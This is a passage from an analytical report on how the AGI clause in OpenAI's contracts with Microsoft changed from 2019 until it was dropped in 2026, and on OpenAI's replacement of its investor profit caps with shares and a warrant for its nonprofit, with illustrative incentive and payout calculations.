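OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the business in 2019, so it could exclude AGI from its deal with Microsoft. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, reportedly tried to keep control of AGI after they had sold their company. OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their terms at least three times, and in April 2026 they removed the AGI clause. They have published nothing but summaries of the later versions, so the evidence for the earlier ones comes mostly from press reports and court exhibits.

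### The 2019 licence

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. To help pay for computing power, OpenAI (2019) planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology.

*Not For Private Gain* quotes OpenAI's commitment that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The nonprofit would therefore not have had to buy out Microsoft's rights to AGI before deciding not to commercialise it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a 2023 scenario by the columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, pays investors their capped return and says "bye", and soon nobody needs any Microsoft products.

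The reservation depended on a definition of AGI that the companies kept private for almost seven years. The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the definition, which is the charter's with "systems" changed to "a system". The change could matter, because a collection of specialised models might together do most jobs even if no single model could.

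When OpenAI announced the deal, it described AGI differently, as a system that would master a field of study to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person. A model could meet that description by excelling at fifty sciences and still be unable to do most paid work.

OpenAI's board decided whether AGI had been achieved. According to the technology news site GeekWire, a declaration of AGI by the board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it could veto changes to OpenAI's structure because major decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total. The board's power to declare AGI and Microsoft's veto both became important in 2025.

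### The $100 billion definition

In December 2024 The Information reported on terms that the companies had agreed in 2023, the year Microsoft invested another $10 billion. In the wording Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Information relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors, and neither company has published the 2023 contract.

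Other outlets gave differing versions of the definition. Heise's *General artificial intelligence* describes a model that "generates" at least $100 billion in profit, so OpenAI would have to earn the money first. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* treats the profit as an extra condition, on top of outperforming people at most commercially valuable work. A very successful chatbot business could therefore count as AGI under Heise's version but not under The Decoder's.

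The figure makes sense for an investor. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), Microsoft set a target in its early 2023 planning documents of a $92 billion return on investments of about $13 billion, roughly seven times its money. If AGI did not count as reached until OpenAI's systems could earn investors their maximum return, Microsoft would lose access only when it could expect to be close to its target.

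The same definition was much less useful to the nonprofit. The obvious way to show that a system can earn $100 billion is to sell it widely for several years, and by then the nonprofit could hardly keep it off the market. The wait could also have been long. Heise put OpenAI's expected loss for 2024 at around $5 billion, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI expected no annual profit before 2029. If it earned $25 billion a year from 2029, its total profits would reach $100 billion at the end of 2032.

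It is less clear who would have decided that OpenAI's systems had this ability. Wired reported in 2025 that OpenAI's board could still declare AGI alone under the original definition, but that Microsoft had to agree before the profit-based milestone counted. A source cited by The Information said Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Public evidence does not settle whether this is right, but if it is, the clause threatened Microsoft's access much less than most accounts suggest.

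### The 2025 renegotiation

In January 2025 Microsoft (2025) said its main rights ran through 2030. These were access to OpenAI's intellectual property, a share of revenue, and the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Other companies' software uses the models through this API. The New York Times had reported in October 2024 that the clause was meant to stop a company like Microsoft from misusing AGI, but that OpenAI's executives now saw it as a way to get a better contract.

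One of the disputes that followed concerned an unpublished OpenAI paper that sorted AI systems into levels of capability. Wired reported in June 2025 that the paper had complicated the talks. If the scale had been published, Microsoft could have cited it to challenge a premature declaration of AGI, and OpenAI could have cited it to defend a declaration if a new model scored highly enough. An unfortunate side effect of this safety clause is that it gives OpenAI a reason to be careful about publishing ways to measure AGI, since the company may one day declare that it has achieved it.

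OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval for its restructuring. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year, and according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, as much as $10 billion was at risk. On 11 September Microsoft and OpenAI announced a non-binding memorandum, which, according to GeekWire, gave them 45 days to finish the terms. Microsoft had the stronger bargaining position because it could hold up billions of dollars within weeks, while OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI at some uncertain date, which Microsoft would certainly contest.

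The companies signed the new agreement on 28 October 2025. According to the summary OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The panel could reject a claim by OpenAI but could not act until OpenAI made one. GeekWire instead describes the panel as making the declaration itself, which would have been a much larger power.

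If the panel verified AGI, three things would change.

- OpenAI would stop owing Microsoft a share of new revenue, although it would pay what it already owed over a longer period.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. It would lose them in 2030 in any case.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure's exclusivity for the API, would end.

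Microsoft would lose money and exclusivity if the panel confirmed AGI, but it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided. Those rights now covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the companies did not explain. The research rights that Microsoft stood to lose were narrow, covering training methods and models meant only for internal use, but not model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), architecture or fine-tuning code.

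The summary leaves some doubt about when each term would end. The revenue share would end once the panel "verifies" AGI. The limit on computing power, which applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI, would end once AGI was "declared". Exclusivity lasted simply "until" AGI. If the panel had taken six months to decide, or had rejected the claim, the companies would have had to consult the full contract to find out which rules applied in the meantime.

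This agreement and the accompanying restructuring ended the reservation of AGI for the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain found that the nonprofit had no right left to govern AGI beyond its powers over safety decisions and the PBC's board. The group called this "a poignant loss", though it accepted that the reservation would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to go public. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and the clause's remaining terms were mostly financial.

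### The end of the clause

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but they did not publish either.

Two months later they changed the contract again. OpenAI (2026) announced the new terms on 27 April. It will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider.

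The announcement did not mention AGI. Willison and Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, both concluded that the clause was finished, and they are almost certainly right about the payments and the model licence. The announcement did not cover Microsoft's research rights, which were due to end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030. The unpublished text could therefore still refer to AGI, though the reference would have little effect.

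OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). GeekWire, citing The Information, reports that these payments are capped at a total of $38 billion. At the 20% rate, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion in revenue (38 ÷ 0.2). Microsoft had also been paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, but it no longer has to, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

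| Version and evidence | Trigger | Certifier | Result for Microsoft | Result for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: announcement and court exhibit | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Gained a licence and a large cloud customer, but no rights to AGI | Gained $1 billion and kept AGI for the nonprofit |
| 2023: press reports | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Disputed; reportedly needed Microsoft's agreement | Could expect most of its return before losing access | Gained investment, but had a harder milestone to reach |
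| October 2025: published summary | AGI, by an unpublished definition | OpenAI declares, then a panel verifies | Gained rights to models built after AGI and freedom to pursue AGI | Gained consent to restructure; lost the reservation of AGI and the power to certify alone |
| February 2026: joint statement | Unchanged | Unchanged | No change | No change |
| April 2026: published summary | None for payments or the model licence | None needed | Gained predictable payments; lost exclusivity | Gained a cap and a free choice of cloud providers; lost the chance to end payments early |

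### What OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI

Consider a simplified contract in which OpenAI alone certifies AGI and its declaration ends the revenue share. Its net gain from declaring is

s × R × T − (L + K + G)

where s is the share of revenue it pays, R its annual revenue, T the number of years of payments it avoids, L the expected cost of litigation, K the cost of losing some of its cloud supply, and G the cost of extra attention from regulators.

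GeekWire reports that OpenAI's revenue was more than $20 billion in 2025. At the reported rate of 20%, OpenAI would owe Microsoft about $4 billion a year. Suppose revenue stays at $20 billion, payments would otherwise run to the end of 2030, and AGI really arrives at the start of 2028. The costs in the table are invented, and all amounts are in billions of dollars.

| When OpenAI declares | Payments avoided | Litigation | Lost cloud supply | Regulators | Net gain |
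|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (start of 2026) | 5 × 4 = 20 | 11 | 5 | 2 | +2 |
| On time (start of 2028) | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 | 4 | 2 | +3 |
| Late (start of 2030) | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An early declaration is expensive to defend because Microsoft would have a good case. With these numbers, OpenAI does best by declaring on time, but only by a small margin. If its revenue were $40 billion a year, the payments avoided would double and the net gains would be $22 billion for declaring early, $15 billion for declaring on time and $3 billion for declaring late. OpenAI would then prefer to declare two years too soon, unless the higher stakes also raised the extra cost of doing so by more than $7 billion. The incentive to declare early therefore grows with OpenAI's revenue, whether or not its systems are any closer to AGI.

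Losing cloud supply might cost OpenAI less than the amount assumed in the table, because Microsoft would hurt itself by retaliating and so would probably hesitate to cut OpenAI off. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ*. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion.

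If the same company had instead made a pledge under which declaring AGI cost it $4 billion a year until the end of 2030, declaring early would cost $20 billion and declaring on time $12 billion. Declaring late would cost $4 billion plus, say, $1 billion in lost reputation. Saying nothing would cost only perhaps $3 billion in lost reputation, because nobody could easily prove that OpenAI had AGI, so the company would stay silent. Only the direction of the payment differs from the previous case, since the technology, the evidence and the people judging it are the same.

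A partial remedy would be for the same declaration to end a payment to Microsoft and start an equal payment to the public. If both payments were $4 billion, OpenAI would have no financial reason to choose one date over another. OpenAI's actual promises slightly resembled this arrangement, because the 2019 contract and the stop-and-assist clause used nearly the same definition of AGI. If OpenAI had argued for a low standard in a dispute with Microsoft, a rival could more easily have claimed that it, too, was close to AGI. But declaring that it had AGI would not have obliged OpenAI to assist anyone, so the two incentives never offset each other directly.

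OpenAI could also profit from the clause without using it. If Microsoft thought there was a 10% chance of a declaration that would cost it $20 billion, it should have been willing to give up as much as $2 billion to remove the risk. OpenAI's executives reportedly saw the clause as a path to better terms, perhaps for this reason. OpenAI is not known to have declared AGI under any version of the contract.

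### Profit tests, consent and expert panels

Profits are easier to check than AGI, but the reported test was about systems' "ability" to generate them, so someone would have had to forecast them. That person would have needed to know what period to count and whether to subtract the cost of developing the next model. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, so they presumably expected its future profits to far exceed $100 billion, though hardly anyone thought it already had AGI. Much of that value came from systems OpenAI had yet to build, which is a good reply to anyone who claimed it had passed the test, but the two sides would still be arguing about forecasts.

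Requiring OpenAI to have earned the money would be clearer, and it is a reasonable way to decide when an investor has received enough. But it is a poor way to decide when a technology has become too important to sell, because profits depend heavily on business conditions. A price war could keep them low long after AGI arrived, and a popular advertising business could raise them beforehand. OpenAI could also shift the date by changing how much it spends on computing power.

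Another possible remedy is to require the counterparty's consent. Microsoft would have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but it also had a strong incentive to refuse consent when the claim was true. It would have asked for something in return, so every declaration would have led to a renegotiation. A contract can forbid a party from unreasonably withholding consent and send disagreements to an arbitrator, but then the arbitrator effectively decides whether AGI has been reached.

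The expert panel was the most promising of the remedies, at least against false declarations, because even an imperfect panel can remove the incentive to declare early. Suppose that in the simplified contract a panel approves 10% of early declarations and 80% of those made on time, and that OpenAI's other costs do not change. An early declaration then saves an expected $2 billion (0.1 × 20) and costs $18 billion, so OpenAI loses $16 billion. Declaring on time saves an expected $9.6 billion (0.8 × 12) and costs $9 billion, so it is still slightly better than not declaring. If revenue doubles, declaring early still loses $14 billion, while declaring on time gains $10.2 billion.

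However, the panel agreed in October 2025 could only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made. If a pledge cost the company money, it would not make the declaration, and the panel would have nothing to check. The arrangement protected Microsoft from a false claim, but it did not protect the public if OpenAI reached AGI and did not say so. A panel for a pledge like the stop-and-assist clause would need the power to open an inquiry itself, or at the request of a regulator or a rival, and to see unreleased models during that inquiry.

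### What the companies never disclosed about the panel

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had not revealed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. As far as is known, they never revealed these details. They also did not disclose who would appoint and pay the members, how soon the panel had to rule after a declaration, or whether OpenAI could try again after a rejection.

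How the members were appointed could have decided the outcome. In commercial arbitration, each side often chooses one member and those two choose a third, whose vote settles most disputes. That would have been a fair way to settle an argument over money between OpenAI and Microsoft, but neither company would have had a reason to choose someone to represent the public. Few people also understand the most advanced models without having worked for an AI company, invested in one or hoped to do so.

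The panel would also have depended on OpenAI for evidence. To judge whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, the panel would have needed a representative sample of jobs, people to compare with the system, and enough time to see whether the system could work for weeks without help. Published benchmarks would not have been enough, and OpenAI could have chosen which internal results to present. Microsoft would have wanted to inspect the model and call its own experts, and would have had a good claim to do so, but by then it was also free to build a competing AGI.

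The panel would have needed people who could design and run workplace trials to apply the 2019 wording, but accountants and economists to apply the 2023 wording. In February 2026 the companies said publicly that the contractual definition had not changed, but did not say which definition was in force. The 2019 wording became public only in May 2026, after the payments had stopped depending on it.

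The companies' leaders had cast doubt on the idea. In August 2025, about two months before the panel appeared in the contract, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said they would decide what their planned automated researcher amounted to when they built it, instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. That is a sensible way to run a research programme, but a poor basis for a panel that has to apply one definition to a claim worth billions of dollars a year.

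### Why both companies gave it up

The companies gave simplicity, flexibility and certainty as their reasons for the April 2026 changes. OpenAI wrote that greater predictability would help both companies build and run AI on a large scale. This is plausible, because a company planning data centres years ahead needs to know what it will owe and which clouds it may use. An undisclosed panel applying an undisclosed definition made both harder to predict.

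The immediate cause was OpenAI's dealings with Amazon. According to The Decoder, The Information reported that OpenAI planned to sell products through Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft thought this might breach their contract. Amazon had said in February that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly negotiated the changes themselves. Foley notes that Microsoft had hinted at disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action, and that the April terms seemed to make official what was already happening.

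Outside analysts saw other motives. Wes Miller of Directions on Microsoft, the research firm where Foley works, thought the change should help distract regulators worried that Microsoft was locking customers in. He also read it as an admission that neither company was clearly in the lead any more. A colleague, David Berry, stressed that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with Anthropic. None of these explanations is mainly about AGI. The companies seem to have dropped the clause because they were renegotiating the contract anyway and neither wanted the clause enough to insist on it.

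Each company also had a good reason to drop the AGI clause. Microsoft no longer had to worry that a declaration of AGI would end OpenAI's payments to it. OpenAI gave up a chance to escape those payments early, but since October 2025 that had required a panel's approval, and the new cap offers similar relief if OpenAI is very successful, which is when it matters most. If OpenAI's revenue averaged $50 billion a year over five years, a 20% share would come to $50 billion, and the reported cap would save it $12 billion. Applying the cap also requires only accounting, not a judgment about whether AGI has been achieved.

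OpenAI's plans to go public probably helped too. A company selling shares has to describe its important contracts and their risks. OpenAI would find it awkward to explain that its largest partner's payments might stop on a date that depended on OpenAI's own announcement, especially if the announcement also raised its share price.

### Whether AGI can work as a contractual trigger

The clause had several faults that better drafting could have avoided. The parties reportedly changed the definition without publishing it, the company with the most to gain would originally have certified AGI, and a single declaration would have moved billions of dollars at once. Other industries handle uncertain milestones quite well. For example, a drug company often agrees to pay a seller more if a regulator approves the drug. This works mainly because the regulator decides for its own reasons and publishes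 the result.

No regulator yet certifies AGI, but parties could come closer to that model by naming concrete tests in advance and attaching part of the consequences to each. Suppose a contract listed five tests, such as running a software project for a month without help, and the revenue share fell from 20% by four percentage points each time an outside laboratory confirmed that a system had passed one. At $20 billion in annual revenue, a dispute about one test would be worth $0.8 billion a year, compared with $4 billion if a single trigger ended the whole share. The parties would have less to gain by cheating and would not have to agree on when AGI arrived.

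Better drafting has limits. Tests chosen in 2019 would have looked dated by 2023, and a company can train its models to pass a known test without making them much more useful. If the parties let someone update the tests, they have to trust that person or fight about each revision. OpenAI and Microsoft could solve this problem for payments by using dates and a cap. Neither would settle who should control AGI, because a fixed date might fall years before or after the technology arrives.

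The clause's history is therefore weak evidence that AGI can never serve as a trigger, because nobody invoked the clause and the panel never had a case. It is stronger evidence that such a clause needs a third party whose consent is required to change it. The reservation of AGI was meant to protect humanity from commercial misuse of the technology, but even a perfect definition of AGI would not have stopped OpenAI and Microsoft from bargaining the reservation away. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware were in a position to demand that it be kept, but the concessions they obtained did not include keeping AGI under the nonprofit's control.

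## OpenAI's profit caps and the share warrant that replaced them

Since 2019, OpenAI had capped what its investors could earn and promised the rest to its nonprofit. The October 2025 restructuring also ended this promise, the company's main one about money. With the consent of both attorneys general, OpenAI replaced the profit caps with ordinary shares and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. The nonprofit became much richer on paper, but it lost its claim to most of what OpenAI would earn if the company succeeded on the scale its founders had imagined.

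### How the 2019 cap worked

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap in advance and expected to set lower ones in later rounds. According to Fortune, Microsoft was not part of the first round, so its cap was separate.

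OpenAI did not publish the later caps. The blog post *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”* cites Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was "single digits now", which apparently referred to new investments.

OpenAI designed its profit caps for extreme success, in which case it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. Not For Private Gain quotes Altman as saying in 2020 that a company with AGI might capture all future value in the universe, and that no single group of investors should have all of that value.

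Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for a tenth of OpenAI, valuing it at $10 billion. Suppose also that OpenAI issues no more shares and eventually pays out its full value. The table compares a 100-fold cap with a tenfold cap, in billions of dollars.

| Company value | Uncapped value of the stake | Investor, 100-fold cap | Nonprofit, 100-fold cap | Investor, tenfold cap | Nonprofit, tenfold cap |
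|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 500 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 10 | 490 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 4,900 | 10 | 4,990 |

The 100-fold cap doesn't reduce this investor's return until the company is worth more than $1 trillion. Any additional earnings from the stake then go to the nonprofit, which would receive 98% of the stake's total earnings if the company were worth $50 trillion.

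### A windfall pledge that needed no AGI test

The cap was a milestone-triggered pledge whose trigger was an investor's return. An accountant could check whether an investor had reached it by adding up past payments and comparing them with the original investment. Nobody had to decide whether AGI had arrived or forecast what a system could earn, as the profit test reportedly in the Microsoft contract required. The parties also had little to gain by arguing about the exact moment, because an investor paid one dollar too many gained only that dollar, whereas a declaration of AGI could have moved billions at once.

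However, the cap applied to money paid out, and OpenAI could delay paying anyone. It warned investors that it might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash. The nonprofit was also last in line, according to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*. The earliest investors and employees were paid first, then Microsoft, and the nonprofit received the surplus only after the caps were exhausted. To guard against favouritism, OpenAI allowed only directors without a financial stake to vote on payouts to investors and employees.

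Altman told Congress in 2023 that "binding legal commitments" capped investors' profits. These commitments stopped investors from demanding more than their agreements allowed, but investors would gain if OpenAI loosened the agreements, so they had no reason to object. Only the nonprofit's board and the attorneys general were in a position to resist on the public's behalf.

### The reported 20% annual rise

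OpenAI may have loosened the caps well before it removed them. The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, which adds that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. The company is not known to have confirmed it since. Reports in two established publications are fairly good evidence, though both may have relied on the same source.

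If the 20% annual increase compounded, a cap would be about 95 times as high after 25 years (1.2²⁵ ≈ 95.4). A 100-fold cap would become 9,540-fold, and the investor who paid $1 billion could keep up to $9.5 trillion. The company would have to be worth about $95 trillion in 2050, instead of $1 trillion, before the nonprofit received anything from that stake. If OpenAI instead added 20% of the original cap each year, the cap would reach only 600-fold, but "20% a year" normally means compounding.

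Because the cap compounds, it limits the speed of an investor's gains more than their total size. An investor who was below the cap in 2025 and whose stake then grew by 20% a year or less would never reach it.

OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to raise the cap somewhat. A tenfold return over 25 years is only about 9.6% a year, and a fixed cap becomes less attractive the longer a company reinvests its earnings. But a 20% annual increase is far more than investors would need to keep up with inflation, and it could have made the promise to the nonprofit nearly worthless unless OpenAI grew extraordinarily fast.

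### The shares and the warrant

Since 28 October 2025 every shareholder in OpenAI has held the same kind of ordinary stock, with no cap. The Foundation received 26%, which Taylor valued at about $130 billion. This implies a company worth $500 billion (130 ÷ 0.26), the valuation Fortune (2025) reported at the start of October. Press reports from 2023, cited by Not For Private Gain, put the nonprofit's earlier equity at about 2%, on top of its right to profits above the caps. In January 2025 the stake under discussion was reportedly worth about $30 billion, far less than the Foundation eventually received.

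The warrant gives the Foundation additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold, but accounts differ on when the rise must happen. Not For Private Gain describes a tenfold increase "within 15 years". OpenAI says the Foundation will receive the shares if the "share price increases greater than tenfold after 15 years", and that the number of shares depends on how far the price exceeds a set price "at expiration (15 years)".

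OpenAI's wording suggests that the share price will be measured once, in October 2040. In that case, if the price rose twelvefold by 2035 and then fell back to nine times its starting level, the Foundation would receive nothing in 2040. If a rise at any time within the 15 years were enough, the Foundation could collect in 2035. OpenAI's explanation is better evidence than its critics' summary, but neither reading can be confirmed without the warrant, which is unpublished.

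Warrants that pay out in shares commonly use this formula:

shares received = N × (P − K) ÷ P

where N is the number of shares the warrant covers, P the share price at expiry and K the set price. If K is ten times the October 2025 price, the Foundation receives nothing at exactly tenfold, half of N at twentyfold and 90% of N at a hundredfold. This fits OpenAI's statement that the Foundation receives more equity the further the price exceeds the set price.

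If the number of shares stays the same, OpenAI would be worth $5 trillion once its share price had risen tenfold. Reaching that in 15 years would take growth of about 16.6% a year (10^(1/15) ≈ 1.166). The warrant depends on the price per share, so issuing new shares would raise the company value required. With 20% more shares, it would be $6 trillion.

OpenAI has made quick progress towards it. The company was worth $852 billion by June 2026, when it filed confidentially to go public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September investors offered to buy shares at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI sought $1.5 trillion, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. By 1 December OpenAI had lowered its target to $1.25 trillion and had not completed the round, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of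 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

The $852 billion valuation is 1.7 times the 2025 figure, and $1.25 trillion would be 2.5 times. To reach $5 trillion by October 2040, the company's valuation would need to grow by about 14% a year from $852 billion, or less than 11% a year from $1.25 trillion. The share price has risen somewhat less than the valuation, because part of each increase is cash from new investors.

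### How large the warrant might be

OpenAI has not published the number of shares the warrant covers. The best clue is a tax filing obtained by The New York Times, which reported that the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025 (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026). The rights are probably the warrant, since 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the filing, lists warrants among the Foundation's holdings.

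If $26.8 billion was an estimate of the warrant's value at the time, the standard option-pricing formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the company it covers. The result depends heavily on how volatile the share price is assumed to be. With annual volatility of 60% and an interest rate of 4%, the right to buy a share in 15 years at ten times today's price is worth about half a share today, so the warrant would cover about a tenth of the company. With volatility of 40%, the same right is worth only a fifth of a share, and the warrant would cover about a quarter. OpenAI's accountants may have used another method.

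The Foundation's main stake has probably shrunk since the restructuring, because OpenAI has raised more money and new shares dilute existing ones. No updated percentage appears to be public. The round now under discussion would dilute the stake only slightly. If OpenAI sold $20 billion of new shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, including the new money, a 26% stake would fall to about 25.6%.

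A public prospectus should answer many of these questions, because companies ordinarily have to describe their large shareholders and outstanding warrants. OpenAI's June filing is still confidential, and EconoTimes reports that the company now expects to go public in the first half of 2027.

### What the nonprofit would receive

OpenAI never published its caps, so any comparison with the new shares needs assumptions. This one assumes that the caps of all investors and employees totaled $1 trillion in 2025, and that the nonprofit would have received 2% of the company's value until investors and employees reached their caps, and everything above the caps after that. The caps either stay fixed or rise by 20% a year until 2040, when they total $15.4 trillion. Under the new structure, the Foundation keeps its 26%, and its warrant covers new shares equal to a tenth of the existing ones. The company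 issues no other new shares and eventually pays out its full value. The amounts are in trillions of dollars.

| Company value in 2040 | Nonprofit, fixed caps | Nonprofit, rising caps | Foundation, 26% stake alone | Foundation, stake and warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 49.0 | 34.6 | 13.0 | 16.0 |

At $1 trillion, the new structure gives the nonprofit 13 times as much as either version of the caps. At $50 trillion, it gives less than half as much as the rising caps and about a third as much as the fixed ones. A warrant covering a quarter of the company would raise the nonprofit's total to about $19.7 trillion, well below what it would get under either version of the caps.

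Whether the nonprofit's 26% stake is worth more than its old claim depends as much on the total of the caps as on the company's future value. If V is the value of the company and C the total of the caps, the nonprofit would have received V − C once everyone else had reached their caps. A 26% stake is worth more than that only if V is less than C ÷ 0.74. At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, and leaving the warrant aside, the shares were worth more only if the caps totalled more than $370 billion. The one reported figure, about $100 billion, covers the earliest investors, including Microsoft. Later investors and employees could have added far more, but nobody outside OpenAI and its investors can calculate the total.

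Some investors may already have reached their caps on paper. When the company was worth $500 billion, anyone who had invested at a valuation below $5 billion had made more than 100 times their money, ignoring dilution. An investor with a ninefold cap would have reached it by investing at a valuation below about $56 billion. The nonprofit may therefore have given up a claim that already had considerable value.

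Suppose there is a 90% chance that OpenAI is worth $1 trillion in 2040, a 9% chance that it is worth $5 trillion and a 1% chance that it is worth $50 trillion. The nonprofit's expected payout is then about $870 billion under the fixed caps, $370 billion under the rising caps and $510 billion under the new structure. Whether the public lost money in 2025 could therefore depend on the 20% rise in the caps, which OpenAI has never confirmed. About 93% of the expected payout under the rising caps comes from the 1% chance of a $50 trillion company, so a small change in that probability could make the rising caps worth more to the nonprofit than the new structure.

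### OpenAI's case for the change

OpenAI's main argument is that it could not raise enough money under the old structure. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) says that many potential investors stayed out of recent rounds because OpenAI could not offer them ordinary equity. Those who did invest made their money conditional on a change of structure. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. If OpenAI fell far behind such rivals, a claim to its profits above the caps would be worth nothing.

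This is a serious argument. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion while the caps were still in place, but it had already announced that it would remove them, and investors probably took that into account. It is less clear that OpenAI had to remove every cap. It could have offered new investors ordinary shares while keeping the caps on old ones, or written the caps into a simpler kind of share. Early investors had already invested on capped terms, so lifting their caps did not make that money more useful to OpenAI.

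OpenAI also argued that the nonprofit would get resources sooner, and Taylor stressed that they would come "before AGI arrives". He announced an initial $25 billion commitment to the nonprofit's philanthropic work. The nonprofit had only about $14 million at the start of 2025 and gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that it approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to December 2026 and paid out several hundred million.

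Early funding could be especially valuable for safety, since a grant made after a disaster cannot prevent it. Under the caps, the nonprofit might have waited decades for its share. But most of the Foundation's new wealth is in shares, which it has to sell or borrow against before it can spend much. The $1 billion it approved is about 0.6% of the $167 billion in assets it reported for the end of 2025.

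### The critics' case

Not For Private Gain objects mainly to the nonprofit's loss of the extreme upside. It would have welcomed the exchange if the stake and warrant together matched the expected value of the nonprofit's old rights, calculated from the projections OpenAI showed investors, but it thought this unlikely. According to OpenAI, the Foundation's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. The company has not published the caps or the full terms of the warrant, so the public cannot check the board's judgement.

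The extreme cases are also the ones for which OpenAI originally made its promise. If AI took over most paid work and one company became worth $50 trillion, many people might depend on a share of its profits. They would need that share much less if OpenAI were just another successful software company. A comparison of expected dollars leaves out this difference in need.

The critics also argue that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour fast growth when caution might serve the public better, and that this could bias its Safety and Security Committee's decisions about whether to release a model. The committee is supposed to consider only the mission, but it could easily see more money for the Foundation's charitable work as a benefit to the mission.

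This argument is weaker if the warrant depends on the share price in October 2040. Holding back a model for six months in 2027 would then matter only if it lowered the price 13 years later. But as 2040 approached, the directors would have more reason to hurry if the price was just below the threshold.

The warrant also rewards risk. Suppose the company can choose between a certain value of $5 trillion in 2040 and an even chance of $10 trillion or nothing. The Foundation's 26% stake alone is worth an average of $1.3 trillion either way. With a warrant covering a tenth of the company, the gamble is worth an average of about $1.47 trillion, so on money alone the Foundation would prefer to take the risk.

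The critics overlook that the old structure gave the nonprofit a similar incentive. With fixed caps totalling $1 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion from the safe choice and an average of $4.5 trillion from the gamble. But the other investors would have had good reason to object, because the safe choice would have paid them their full $1 trillion and the gamble an average of $500 billion. Now that they are ordinary shareholders, they can expect about $3.7 trillion from the safe choice and $3.5 trillion from the gamble, so they have much less reason to object.

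## The windfall clause: how much a firm would owe, and at what profit

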